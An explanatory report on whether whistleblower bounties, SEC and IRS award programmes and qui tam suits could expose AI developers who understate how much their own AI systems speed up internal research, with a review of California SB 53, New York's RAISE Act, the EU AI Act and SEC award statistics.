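# Whistleblower bounties and qui tam suits as detectors of misreporting by AI developers

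## What AI developers report about themselves and who could reveal a false report

A whistleblower bounty is a payment to someone who reports wrongdoing, made only if the case produces a result, usually a fine or a settlement. The United States uses bounties against people who cheat investors or the government. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, both pay for tips. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, in what lawyers call a qui tam suit. Bounties suit cases in which one party knows the facts and the other has to rely on what that party reports.

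Governments mostly know only what the companies building the most advanced AI tell them about their research. A developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI knows how fast its own research is going because it has the experiment logs, the unreleased models and the staff who use them. If the developer's account is false, the people best placed to correct it are insiders: employees, contractors and embedded evaluators with non-public knowledge of the company.

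### Internal acceleration

Internal acceleration is how much faster a developer's AI research goes because its own AI systems help with it. If a team used to need ten weeks to design, run and interpret a set of training experiments, and now needs five because AI agents do part of the work, internal acceleration on that work is a factor of two. Time saved because the company bought more chips would not count.

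The figure for a whole company is harder to estimate because AI speeds up some tasks far more than others. If coding took five of the original ten weeks, and waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next took the other five, AI that makes coding ten times faster would cut the total to five and a half weeks, making the project about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would only be twice as fast. In general, if coding takes a share *p* of the original time and goes *s* times faster, the whole project goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. A similar bottleneck came up in the discussion of an estimate for Anthropic by Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. So a company can truthfully report an enormous rise in code output alongside a modest internal acceleration, and honest researchers with the same data can disagree about the size of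 that acceleration.

From here on, "understatement" means reporting less internal acceleration than the developer's own evidence shows. A company makes an understatement if it reports 1.5 when its internal estimates centre on 2.5, but not if it measures 1.5 in good faith and turns out to be wrong.

A developer might understate how much AI has sped up its progress because companies have tied consequences to that figure in their own safety policies. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic meets it when the company observes or expects overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. A figure just below two is therefore more convenient for the company than one just above it. A high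 figure may also bring political pressure. Under the headline *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Scripps News (2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Competition is another, more respectable reason for developers to disclose less. Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could accelerate other developers. Outsiders therefore cannot check the conclusion, although withholding evidence is not lying about it. Some incentives favour a high number rather than a low one. A company that is raising money may want to look fast, and it could give investors a higher figure than it gives regulators.

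### The self-reports that exist in December 2026

A self-report is a statement about a developer's models or research that the developer files with an authority or publishes under a legal duty. None of the three main AI statutes, in California, New York and the European Union, requires a developer to report its internal acceleration. But each requires statements on related subjects, which could contain understatements.

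California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts the main duties on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk and a transparency report with each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

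The quarterly summary covers internal use, which is where internal acceleration happens, but the statute does not oblige a developer to measure the speed of its research or to give a figure, because the summary is about catastrophic risk. The statute defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Doubling the speed of research does not in itself meet this definition, though a developer might still discuss acceleration when assessing how likely a model is to escape control.

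The public does not see these summaries either. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, lawmakers removed assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and settled for confidential summaries to the Office. An outside researcher therefore cannot compare what a company told the state with what it told the public, but an insider who has seen both can.

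SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from their models or about their management of that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such a statement about their compliance with their own frameworks. "Materially" means that the falsehood has to matter to the decision of the person who relies on it, a requirement lawyers call materiality. The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty.

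An understatement could break this rule indirectly. Suppose a company's framework promises extra safeguards once internal acceleration reaches two. The company adds none and declares that it has complied, although its own data show that acceleration passed that level months earlier. The declaration is a false statement about compliance, even though no statute requires the company to report the acceleration figure. If the promise appears only in a voluntary safety policy, separate from the framework that the company publishes under SB 53, the compliance rule does not cover it, and a prosecutor would have to show that the statement concerned catastrophic risk.

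New York's RAISE Act repeats most of this. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. As of December 2026, its reporting duties do not yet bind anyone. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state already opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November and that the Attorney General announced an enforcement unit a week later.

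The quarterly summaries of internal-use risk will go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's SB 53, the same ban on materially false statements and the same good-faith exception. It does not mention the speed of research, but it allows the office to consider additional reporting requirements by regulation where these would help safety and transparency. New York could plausibly use that power to ask developers to report the acceleration of their internal research without new legislation. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power.

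Other American measures are not yet in force. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists an Illinois law, SB 315, that starts in 2027. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have introduced a bill that would require audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

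Under the EU AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for such models. The documentation must include the model's architecture, training process, data and computing resources, but not the pace of the developer's research. For models that pose "systemic risk", the company must also assess and mitigate those risks and report serious incidents to the Office. The Commission can fine a company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. The voluntary code of practice under the Act comes closest to covering research pace. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the model capabilities that signatories should consider when they look for systemic risks, but that ability is different from how much faster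 the company now works. A model that a company uses only in-house, and never places on the EU market, may fall outside all of these duties.

The fullest public statements about internal acceleration come from documents that no statute requires. Anthropic's risk reports, which have a public version, include a section on "Risks from automated R&D". The August 2026 report stated that AI was making research at the company significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had by then crossed its early warning threshold. The February report had drawn on internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, all of which METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"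 section* classed as non-public evidence.

A voluntary risk report counts as a self-report in the strict sense only if it also fulfills a legal duty, for example by including the summaries that SB 53 requires with a new model. But California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to voluntary documents as well as required ones.

Securities filings go to the SEC and to investors, and federal law forbids materially false or misleading statements in them. The disclosure rules do not specifically require companies to report internal acceleration. A company must address it only if it bears on something the rules do require, such as the main risks of the business, or if omitting it would make another statement misleading. Anthropic nonetheless raised the subject in the filings for its stock market listing. Cotra reports that in early November 2026 the company stated that it "may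 imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra compared METR's assessment with the wording of the company's policy and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Developers also report to government customers. An agency that buys AI services can demand any information it writes into the contract, but general procurement rules do not require developers to report internal acceleration. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, described a related channel, a nominally voluntary federal scheme for testing advanced models before release that was close to final in July. Knowingly telling a federal agency a material falsehood can be a crime even when the company was free to say nothing. A company can therefore usually stay silent about its acceleration legally, and runs a legal risk mainly if it gives a figure.

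### Three ways to get insiders to speak

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) argues that often only the people who helped create a model have the information and expertise to identify its risks. The same seems true, perhaps more so, of how much AI speeds up a developer's own work, because outsiders can test a released model but can't observe the work inside the company. The law has three main ways to get such people to come forward.

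Retaliation protection forbids employers to punish whistleblowers, or compensates those who have been punished. At best it puts employees back where they would have been without the punishment, so it gives them no reward for speaking, and they usually have to bring a case to get anything. SB 53 protects certain safety staff in this way, while the RAISE Act has no such section of its own.

Under an award programme, an agency investigates the tip, brings the case and pays the tipster a share of the sanction, the money it collects from the violator. The tipster gets nothing if the agency declines to act. Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers between 2012 and mid-2025. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets up an award programme. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) describes a proposal by members of Congress for a programme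 modelled on the SEC's, but for a different AI problem, the illegal export of chips and other sensitive technology.

A private person, called the relator, can file a qui tam suit in the government's name without waiting for an agency to start a case. The government then investigates and decides whether to take over. If it declines, the relator can usually continue alone. But the False Claims Act covers only false claims for payment from the government and false statements made to avoid paying money already owed to it, so a false safety report with no payment attached falls outside the Act. The state AI laws do not give relators another way to sue over such a report, since California reserves penalty suits to its Attorney General and New York's statute expressly creates no private right to sue.

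| Instrument | Who investigates | Who sues | Who pays the whistleblower | What triggers payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation protection | A labour agency or a court, which looks into the punishment and not the false report | Usually the punished whistleblower | The employer | Proof of retaliation, or a settlement |
| Award programme | The agency that receives the tip | The agency or government lawyers | The government, from sanctions | Money collected in a case that the tip helped |
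| Qui tam suit | The relator's lawyers and the Justice Department | The relator, unless the government takes over | The government, or the defendant through the recovery | A judgment or settlement that brings in money |

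## SEC awards: how a tip is paid for and when it would reach an AI developer

Congress created the SEC's award programme in 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act added section 21F to the Securities Exchange Act, the main federal law on trading in securities. The programme pays only for information about violations of securities law, which protects investors, so an insider who knows that an AI developer has misreported its research can earn an award only if the false report also broke that law.

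### From a tip to a payment

Suppose a sales manager at a listed software company learns that a third of the customers in its annual report do not exist. The manager sends the SEC a tip through its website or on a paper form, and declares under penalty of perjury that it is true. To stay anonymous, the manager has to hire a lawyer, who checks the client's identity and files the tip. The manager then doesn't have to give the SEC a name until just before it pays an award.

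The tip must be voluntary, meaning the manager submits it before the SEC or certain other authorities have asked the manager about the subject. It must also be original. The manager must know the facts first-hand or have worked them out independently, and the SEC must not already have them from someone else. Outsiders can also qualify if they analyse public data and find something not generally known.

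SEC staff decide whether to investigate, and they usually tell the tipster little about their progress. A tip can qualify for an award if it leads them to open an investigation or contributes significantly to one already under way. If the case ends in sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC posts a notice on its website. According to the SEC, the tipster must then apply within 90 days to receive an award. Staff make a preliminary decision, which the tipster can contest, and the commissioners issue the final order. The tipster can appeal a refusal in federal court, but not the percentage awarded if it falls within the range that Congress set.

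That range is 10% to 30% of the sanctions collected. If the SEC orders the software company to pay $50 million and the company pays in full, the manager receives between $5 million and $15 million. If the company goes bankrupt after paying $20 million, the range falls to between $2 million and $6 million. The manager receives no money if the company never pays. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a case in which a whistleblower explained complicated transactions to the staff and identified key witnesses. The SEC granted an award but made no payment because it had not collected any money. Several whistleblowers in one case share a single award of at most 30%. Money that another authority collects in a related case, such as a criminal fine, can add to the total.

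The SEC sets the award within this range based mainly on how significant the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. It can reduce an award if the whistleblower delayed unreasonably or took part in the misconduct. In fiscal year 2025, it did so eight times for delay and four times for culpability.

In smaller cases, the SEC has presumed since December 2020 that a claimant with no such marks against them should get the full 30%, if that is no more than $5 million. The presumption therefore covers cases in which the government collects up to about $16.7 million. As a result, a larger case can produce a smaller award. For example, 30% of $16 million is $4.8 million, while 20% of $20 million is $4 million. The $50 million case is too large for the presumption, so the SEC would set the manager's percentage based on the facts. It cannot lower the percentage merely because the award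 would be large.

### Who can claim, and whether to tell the company first

Under the rules, people whose job is to find wrongdoing generally cannot claim awards for what they learn at work. This covers compliance officers, internal auditors, outside auditors, and firms that a company hires for compliance or internal audit work. Directors and officers generally cannot claim awards for allegations they hear from a colleague or through the company's reporting channels. Without these limits, a compliance officer could profit by letting a problem grow before reporting it to the SEC.

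The restriction has exceptions. Compliance staff can claim an award if they reasonably believe that the SEC needs the information to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. They can also claim once 120 days have passed since they gave the information to the audit committee, the chief legal or compliance officer, or their supervisor. The employment law firm Outten & Golden reviewed the SEC's award orders from 2026 and noted that the agency still grants the maximum award to people covered by an exception. Lawyers are more restricted, because they cannot use a client's confidential information unless the rules of their profession allow them to disclose it.

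Most research staff at an AI developer would face none of these limits. It is less clear whether the limits apply to employees who check that the company follows its own safety framework, or to outside evaluators it invites in. Both groups do something close to compliance work, and they are among those most likely to have seen the company's estimates of internal acceleration. The SEC does not appear to have decided whether such work counts as a compliance function, so a careful lawyer might tell a safety auditor to report internally and wait the 120 days before going to the SEC.

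Employees outside compliance do not have to wait before going to the SEC, but if they report a fraud to the company first, they have 120 days to report it to the SEC and keep their original date. An employee who tells the company on 1 March and the SEC by 29 June is treated as having tipped the SEC on 1 March, ahead of anyone who files in between. If the company investigates and passes its findings to the SEC, the employee also gets credit for those findings.

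The SEC adopted this arrangement in 2011 as a compromise. Business groups had warned that large bounties would lead employees to bypass internal channels, and asked the agency to make internal reporting a condition of any award. The SEC refused, but rewarded internal reporting with the 120-day period and the chance of a higher percentage. In several annual reports up to 2021, it stated that roughly three quarters or more of the employees who won awards had first raised their concerns internally. That figure covers only winners and doesn't show what they would have done without a bounty. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the prediction that employees would stop telling their employers.

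The Supreme Court's decision in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), however, has pushed employees toward reporting to the SEC. It held that Dodd-Frank's retaliation protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who is fired after telling only a manager cannot use it. The safest course for an employee is to tell the manager and the SEC at about the same time, which gives the company little chance to correct a false statement before the SEC hears of it.

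### Agreements that silence employees

A bounty is of little use if employees have signed away their right to speak or to collect the award. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the agency about a possible securities violation, including through a confidentiality agreement. A company can break the rule by putting a clause that impedes such communication in a contract, even if it never enforces the clause.

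The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2015 against the engineering company KBR, which paid $130,000 over a confidentiality form it used in internal investigations. Penalties have since grown, reaching $18 million for J.P. Morgan Securities in January 2024. The rule also covers privately held companies such as the energy company Monolith Resources, which paid $225,000 in 2023 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up any whistleblower award.

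In July 2024, lawyers for anonymous whistleblowers accused OpenAI of much the same thing in a letter to the SEC's chair. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to waive whistleblower awards and to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. They also objected that its non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. They asked the agency to review all of OpenAI's employment, severance and investor agreements and to fine the company for each improper one. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make lawful disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

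The SEC does not appear to have announced any case against OpenAI over these agreements. It neither confirms nor denies most investigations, so it may have found no violation, may have had other priorities or may still be investigating. OpenAI did change its terms, but it began doing so in May 2024, after press reports that former employees risked losing their equity if they criticised the company. Publicity therefore seems to have contributed to the change at least as much as the complaint did.

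Even a successful case might have paid the whistleblowers nothing, since KBR's and Monolith's penalties were both far below the $1 million needed for an award. The rule also protects only talking to the SEC about securities violations, so an OpenAI employee who wanted to warn a different agency about a dangerous model could not have relied on it unless investors had been misled as well.

### Fewer large awards since 2023

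The table covers the SEC's fiscal years, which end on 30 September. The 2023 figures come from Wang's article *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (2026), and the 2024 figures come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). The 2026 figures come from Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026), a summary of the latest report from the whistleblower lawyers at Constantine LLP.

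| Fiscal year | People who received awards | Total awarded | Mean award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 68 | $600 million | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

A few very large cases account for much of the totals. One award of $279 million, the largest in the programme's history, made up almost half of the 2023 total, and two people shared about $98 million in 2024.

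The SEC rejected all 24 whistleblower claims that it decided in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026 (October to December 2025), as Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reported. It was the second time since 2016 that the agency had granted no awards in the first quarter of a fiscal year. In April 2026 it awarded more than $50 million to one person. By 10 August, according to Wang, 27 people had received awards. Three had received nearly 90% of the $88 million disclosed, while fourteen had received less than $500,000 each. The year's remaining 38 awards, worth about $70 million, came in its last seven weeks.

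The mean award at that point was about $3.3 million, well above the previous year's, although Wang's headline calls the average a historic low. The typical award was small. Stephen Kohn, chairman of the National Whistleblower Center, told Wang that small awards and "overly technical denials" were self-defeating, because only large sums bring executives forward. Smoak also thought that the agency had become stingier, but found that it still strongly supported the programme. Both speak for people who represent whistleblowers and have an interest in generous awards.

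A small award may reflect a small recovery rather than stinginess by the SEC. The agency must pay at least 10% of what the government collects, and it presumes the full 30% in most small cases, so a $300,000 award probably means that the government collected only one or two million dollars. The agency has more discretion over denials. In fiscal year 2025 it denied awards to 275 people, although some of their claims had no plausible link to the case. A shortage of money does not explain the low totals, since the fund that pays awards, made up of past sanctions and interest, held $319 million at the end of that year.

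The size of future awards depends more on the cases the SEC brings now. Its enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal year 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), and the money ordered fell to about $1.1 billion. The agency had reported about $2.7 billion for the year before, excluding one old Ponzi scheme case and sums already satisfied elsewhere, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Because awards follow sanctions by months or years, they probably don't yet fully reflect the drop.

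### The odds for a good tip

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal year 2025 and made awards to 48 people, or about one person for every 560 tips. This ratio is not a good estimate of the chance that an insider with documents would be paid.

Two people sent about 12,000 of those tips. They had also sent more than 14,000 of the 24,980 tips that the law firm Phillips & Cohen counted for fiscal year 2024. Without their tips, the total was about 11,000 in both 2023 and 2024, according to the law firm Carlton Fields, and about 15,000 in 2025. A person paid in 2025 may well have written to the SEC in 2019, so a year's awards don't correspond to that year's tips. Several tips can concern the same fraud, and many tipsters are investors complaining about a scheme that took their money. Tipsters classified 55% of tips as market manipulation or offering fraud (selling investments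 through false promises), and 11% as corporate disclosures and financial statements, the category closest to a false statement by an AI developer.

A good tip leads to payment only if staff notice it and open an investigation, the case produces more than $1 million in sanctions, the SEC credits the tip, and the government collects the money. The published totals do not give the probability of any of these steps. Suppose that all 48 awards in a typical year go to well-documented tips from insiders. About one in four such tips would succeed if the SEC received 200 of them a year, but only about one in forty would if it received 2,000, and the published totals are consistent with either number.

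SEC investigations often end without a case. Orrick reports that the agency closed 1,095 of them without taking action in fiscal year 2025. Not all of these began with a whistleblower, and some of the suspects were presumably innocent, so the figure is not a failure rate for good tips. But it does show that a tip can lead to an investigation and still not earn an award.

*The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023), a critique of the programme by Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, centres on the problem of limited staff attention. An agency with thousands of tips has to spend staff time finding the useful ones, and Platt argued that the usual measures of success, total awards and total sanctions, leave out this time. In Platt's account, private lawyers now do much of the sorting. They choose which whistleblowers to represent, write up the evidence in a form that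 SEC staff can use, and take a share of any award. Platt found that well-connected lawyers who handle such cases repeatedly, some of them former SEC officials, were behind a disproportionate share of the successful tips. Nobody reviews these lawyers' fees as a judge would in a class action, and the secrecy that protects whistleblowers also hides their lawyers' role.

Defenders of the programme reply that this sorting spares the SEC some work, because lawyers who get paid only if the client wins have good reason to turn away weak cases. Congress required anonymous tipsters to use a lawyer, and publishing who represented whom could help an employer identify them. The success of former officials also has an innocent explanation, since they know what the SEC needs to prove and can pick their clients. Award data alone cannot show whether they succeed through that skill or through favouritism.

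For tips about AI, the lawyers' incentives matter more than their connections. A lawyer who works for a share of the award will prefer a familiar type of fraud with a large likely sanction. A claim that a company has understated its internal acceleration has no obvious precedent, needs expensive experts and may produce little money, even if the public would gain a lot from it. The insider could still file without a lawyer, but not anonymously, and the tip would be one of thousands the SEC receives.

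### What the SEC has done about false claims about AI

The SEC has already punished companies for misdescribing their AI, usually for exaggerating it. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 to settle charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. In January 2025 the SEC charged Presto Automation over claims that its drive-through ordering product eliminated human order-taking, when people had to step in on most orders. The SEC imposed no penalty on Presto, so a whistleblower could not have earned anything from that case.

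A larger case involved Nate, a start-up whose founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases in its shopping app. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors alleged that the automation rate was essentially zero and that contract workers, many of them in the Philippines, had filled in the orders by hand. Nate was a private company funded by venture capital, so the case shows that the SEC will act on false claims about AI even when no ordinary shareholder has lost money.

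The Nate case was easy to understand because either software completed the purchases or people did, and the workers could describe what they had done. Internal acceleration is less clear-cut. Nate's investors paid too much because the founder overstated what the technology could do, whereas an AI developer that understates its acceleration makes its technology sound less powerful.

Understating good news can also be securities fraud, though the people it cheats are mostly sellers. In the 1960s the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur issued a press release that played down a large ore discovery in Ontario, and some shareholders sold too cheaply as a result. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), a federal appeals court held that the main anti-fraud rule, now known as Rule 10b-5, could apply to such a release. Twenty years later the Supreme Court heard a similar complaint from shareholders of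 Basic Inc., who had sold while the company was falsely denying that it was in merger talks.

### When an understatement would matter to investors

*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) also supplies the test of materiality. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding whether to buy or sell. For an uncertain event, the Court weighed its probability against its size. Suppose that reaching some level of internal acceleration would oblige a developer to hold back a model and lose $5 billion in revenue. If the chance of this is 40% according to the true figures but 5% according to the reported ones, the understatement hides an expected loss of $1.75 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) put Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $17.0 billion, so the hidden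 loss would be about a tenth of a quarter's revenue, which most investors would want to know about.

Anthropic's own filings strongly suggest that the subject is important. On 26 October, the company publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the SEC requires before a company sells shares to the public. The filing listed recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, among its safety risks, as the Chinese business site Huxiu noted in *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and reported that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Mowshowitz also thought that the filing played down the danger considerably.

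Internal acceleration thus affects both the company's value and its risks. If the company understated it, investors might underestimate the chance that regulators or its own safety policy would slow the company down, and pay too much for shares. They might also underestimate how quickly the company was pulling ahead and pay too little, in which case the existing shareholders who sold would lose money. The SEC could prove a violation without working out which effect was larger, because it does not need to show that any investor relied on the statement or lost money. It would need at least one convincing account of why investors cared about the acceleration.

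The state of mind the SEC must prove depends partly on who was misled. Rule 10b-5 protects both buyers and sellers, but it requires the SEC to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it. Parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act require only carelessness, but that section covers only fraud in the offer or sale of securities, so it mainly protects buyers. The SEC could therefore more easily pursue an understatement that hid risks in a share offering than one that led shareholders to sell too cheaply.

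The wording of the statement also matters, because courts have treated a warning that something may happen as misleading when it had already happened. In 2023, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Facebook partly because the company had described the misuse of its users' data as something that could occur, when it knew that it had occurred. In early November 2026, as the previous section described, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. A developer that said this when its internal evidence clearly showed it had already crossed its threshold would run the same risk.

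An estimate of internal acceleration, however, is largely an opinion. Under *Omnicare* (2015), another Supreme Court decision, an opinion in a registration statement is false if the company does not sincerely hold it, and it can mislead if it omits facts about its basis that investors would expect. Cotra's view that Anthropic had already crossed the line does not establish either, because it rests on a different reading of the policy and the evidence. An insider would need something like an internal memo in which the people responsible for the estimate put acceleration well above the published figure.

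Anthropic changed its account in a further amendment on 10 November, stating that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. This makes a case about the threshold harder to bring. An insider who could prove that current models had already doubled the pace of research would still have exposed a false statement about the company's reasons. But investors already knew by then that the company had met the threshold, and the SEC would have to explain why the reason would have changed their decision.

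Other public information could weaken a case too. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. A company accused of hiding its acceleration could point to such figures and argue that investors already knew the important part. But an investor who knew only the eightfold figure could not have told whether research as a whole was going 1.5 or three times as fast.

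Even if the SEC won, the sanction could be small. The agency can make a company give up the profits of a fraud, but a developer that understated how fast it was progressing may have raised less money as a result. The SEC would then depend on civil penalties, which for serious fraud by a company start at a little over $1 million per violation and can rise to the amount it gained. In fiscal year 2026, penalties made up only $343 million of the $1.095 billion in relief, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Reports $1.095 Billion in Fiscal 2026 Ordered Relief* (2026). The rest was mostly surrendered profits. The sanction could be very large, however, if the understatement hid risks and so inflated the price of a large share offering.

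The award of more than $50 million in April 2026 came from a case in which a company had misled investors about the success of one of its units, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026). Since an award cannot exceed 30% of the money collected, the government must have collected at least $167 million. A false account of how a research division is doing would be a fairly similar misstatement, but the SEC might not pursue it. Outten & Golden described an agency with a lean enforcement staff that had disbanded some units to concentrate on traditional harms to investors, such as insider trading and market manipulation.

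### Developers without listed shares

A private developer also commits fraud if it lies to people who buy its shares, as the charges over Nate show. But it makes far fewer statements that the SEC could examine than a public one does. It files no annual report or prospectus, and it informs investors through confidential presentations and data rooms. An insider in the research division may know the true acceleration without knowing what the finance team told investors, and showing a violation requires comparing the two.

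When a company understates a figure, the people who lose money may be colleagues of those who know the truth. Employees of private AI companies often sell shares to outside investors in organised sales, and OpenAI's staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in one such sale in October 2025. If a company let its employees sell on the basis of an understated figure, staff outside the research division could have sold too cheaply, while researchers who knew the figure was too low could have kept their shares.

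A false public safety report from a private company is a more doubtful case, because the SEC would have to connect it to a purchase or sale of securities, for example by showing that the company gave the report to investors during a funding round. If the company sent the report only to a state safety office, that connection would be very hard to show, and the tip would probably earn nothing even if it was true.

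Employees of private companies also have weaker legal protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, but it applies mainly to companies with publicly registered securities and to their contractors. Dodd-Frank covers private companies as well, but it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. To be protected under these two laws, a researcher at a private developer who suspects that investors have been misled would therefore usually have to report to the SEC before raising the matter with a manager.

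## Awards for false tax returns, ship logs and vehicle safety reports

Under American tax, ship pollution and vehicle safety laws, whistleblowers can earn money for exposing false filings even if no investor lost anything. The IRS programme has paid out far more than the other two, but whistleblowers wait about a decade to be paid.

### What the IRS pays for

The Treasury has had the power to reward tax informants since 1867. For most of that time, officials decided whether to pay and how much, and courts would not review their decisions. After complaints that the system was arbitrary, Congress made some awards mandatory in 2006. The law is section 7623 of the tax code, which is still titled *Expenses of detection of underpayments and fraud, etc*.

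Under section 7623(b), the IRS must pay a whistleblower 15% to 30% of what it collects if the tip substantially contributed to the case. The SEC's minimum is 10%. More than $2 million must be in dispute, and if the taxpayer is an individual, they must have earned over $200,000 in at least one of the years concerned. In smaller cases, the IRS may pay an award under section 7623(a) but doesn't have to.

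The total includes penalties and interest, criminal fines, and penalties for breaking the reporting rules that the IRS enforces, such as those on foreign bank accounts. If an accountant reports an employer that then pays $10 million in tax, penalties and interest, the award is between $1.5 million and $3 million. The share falls if the tip rests mainly on public information, or if the whistleblower planned and initiated the evasion.

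The best-known case began in 2007, when Bradley Birkenfeld, an American who had worked for the Swiss bank UBS in Geneva, told US authorities how the bank helped rich Americans hide money. In 2009 UBS paid $780 million to settle criminal charges and began handing over client names, which Swiss bank secrecy had kept from the IRS. Birkenfeld went to prison for his part in the scheme, after prosecutors accused him of holding back information about his biggest client. In September 2012, weeks after his release, the IRS awarded him $104 million. The law denies an award to anyone convicted of a crime that arose from planning and initiating the evasion, but other participants can still receive one.

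### From Form 211 to payment

A whistleblower starts an IRS claim by filing Form 211, signed under penalty of perjury. Unlike the SEC, the IRS does not accept anonymous claims. Whistleblowers can now file the form online, and the IRS (2026) reported in July that submissions had reached unprecedented levels.

The IRS Whistleblower Office rejects forms that are incomplete or make no plausible claim. It sends the rest to the division that would carry out an audit, where a specialist decides whether each tip deserves one. The specialist also removes "tainted" material, which the auditors aren't allowed to rely on. This includes anything the whistleblower obtained illegally and anything legally privileged, such as a lawyer's advice to the company. An insider who copies files indiscriminately may therefore give the IRS evidence it can't use.

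After the audit, the auditors tell the Whistleblower Office how much the tip helped. The office usually cannot pay yet, because the taxpayer can appeal, and even a taxpayer who has paid can usually claim a refund for another two years. Awards come out of the money collected, so the IRS waits until the taxpayer can no longer reclaim it.

The IRS Whistleblower Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2025) was the latest the IRS listed in August 2026. In fiscal 2024 the office received 5,660 submissions and divided them into 14,926 claims, roughly one for each taxpayer named. It paid 105 awards totalling $123.5 million, from $474.7 million collected. The 21 awards made under the mandatory rules averaged $5.7 million, while the other 84 averaged about $36,000. From 2007 to July 2026 the programme recovered more than $8 billion and paid more than $1.4 billion in awards.

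The office closed 13,221 claims in fiscal year 2024, including many from earlier years:

| Reason for closing | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS found nothing it could act on | 9,651 | 73% |
| Valid issue, but too small to justify the staff time | 1,451 | 11% |
| The IRS paid an award | 700 | 5% |
| Valid issue, but too little time left to assess the tax | 613 | 5% |
| Other reasons | 806 | 6% |

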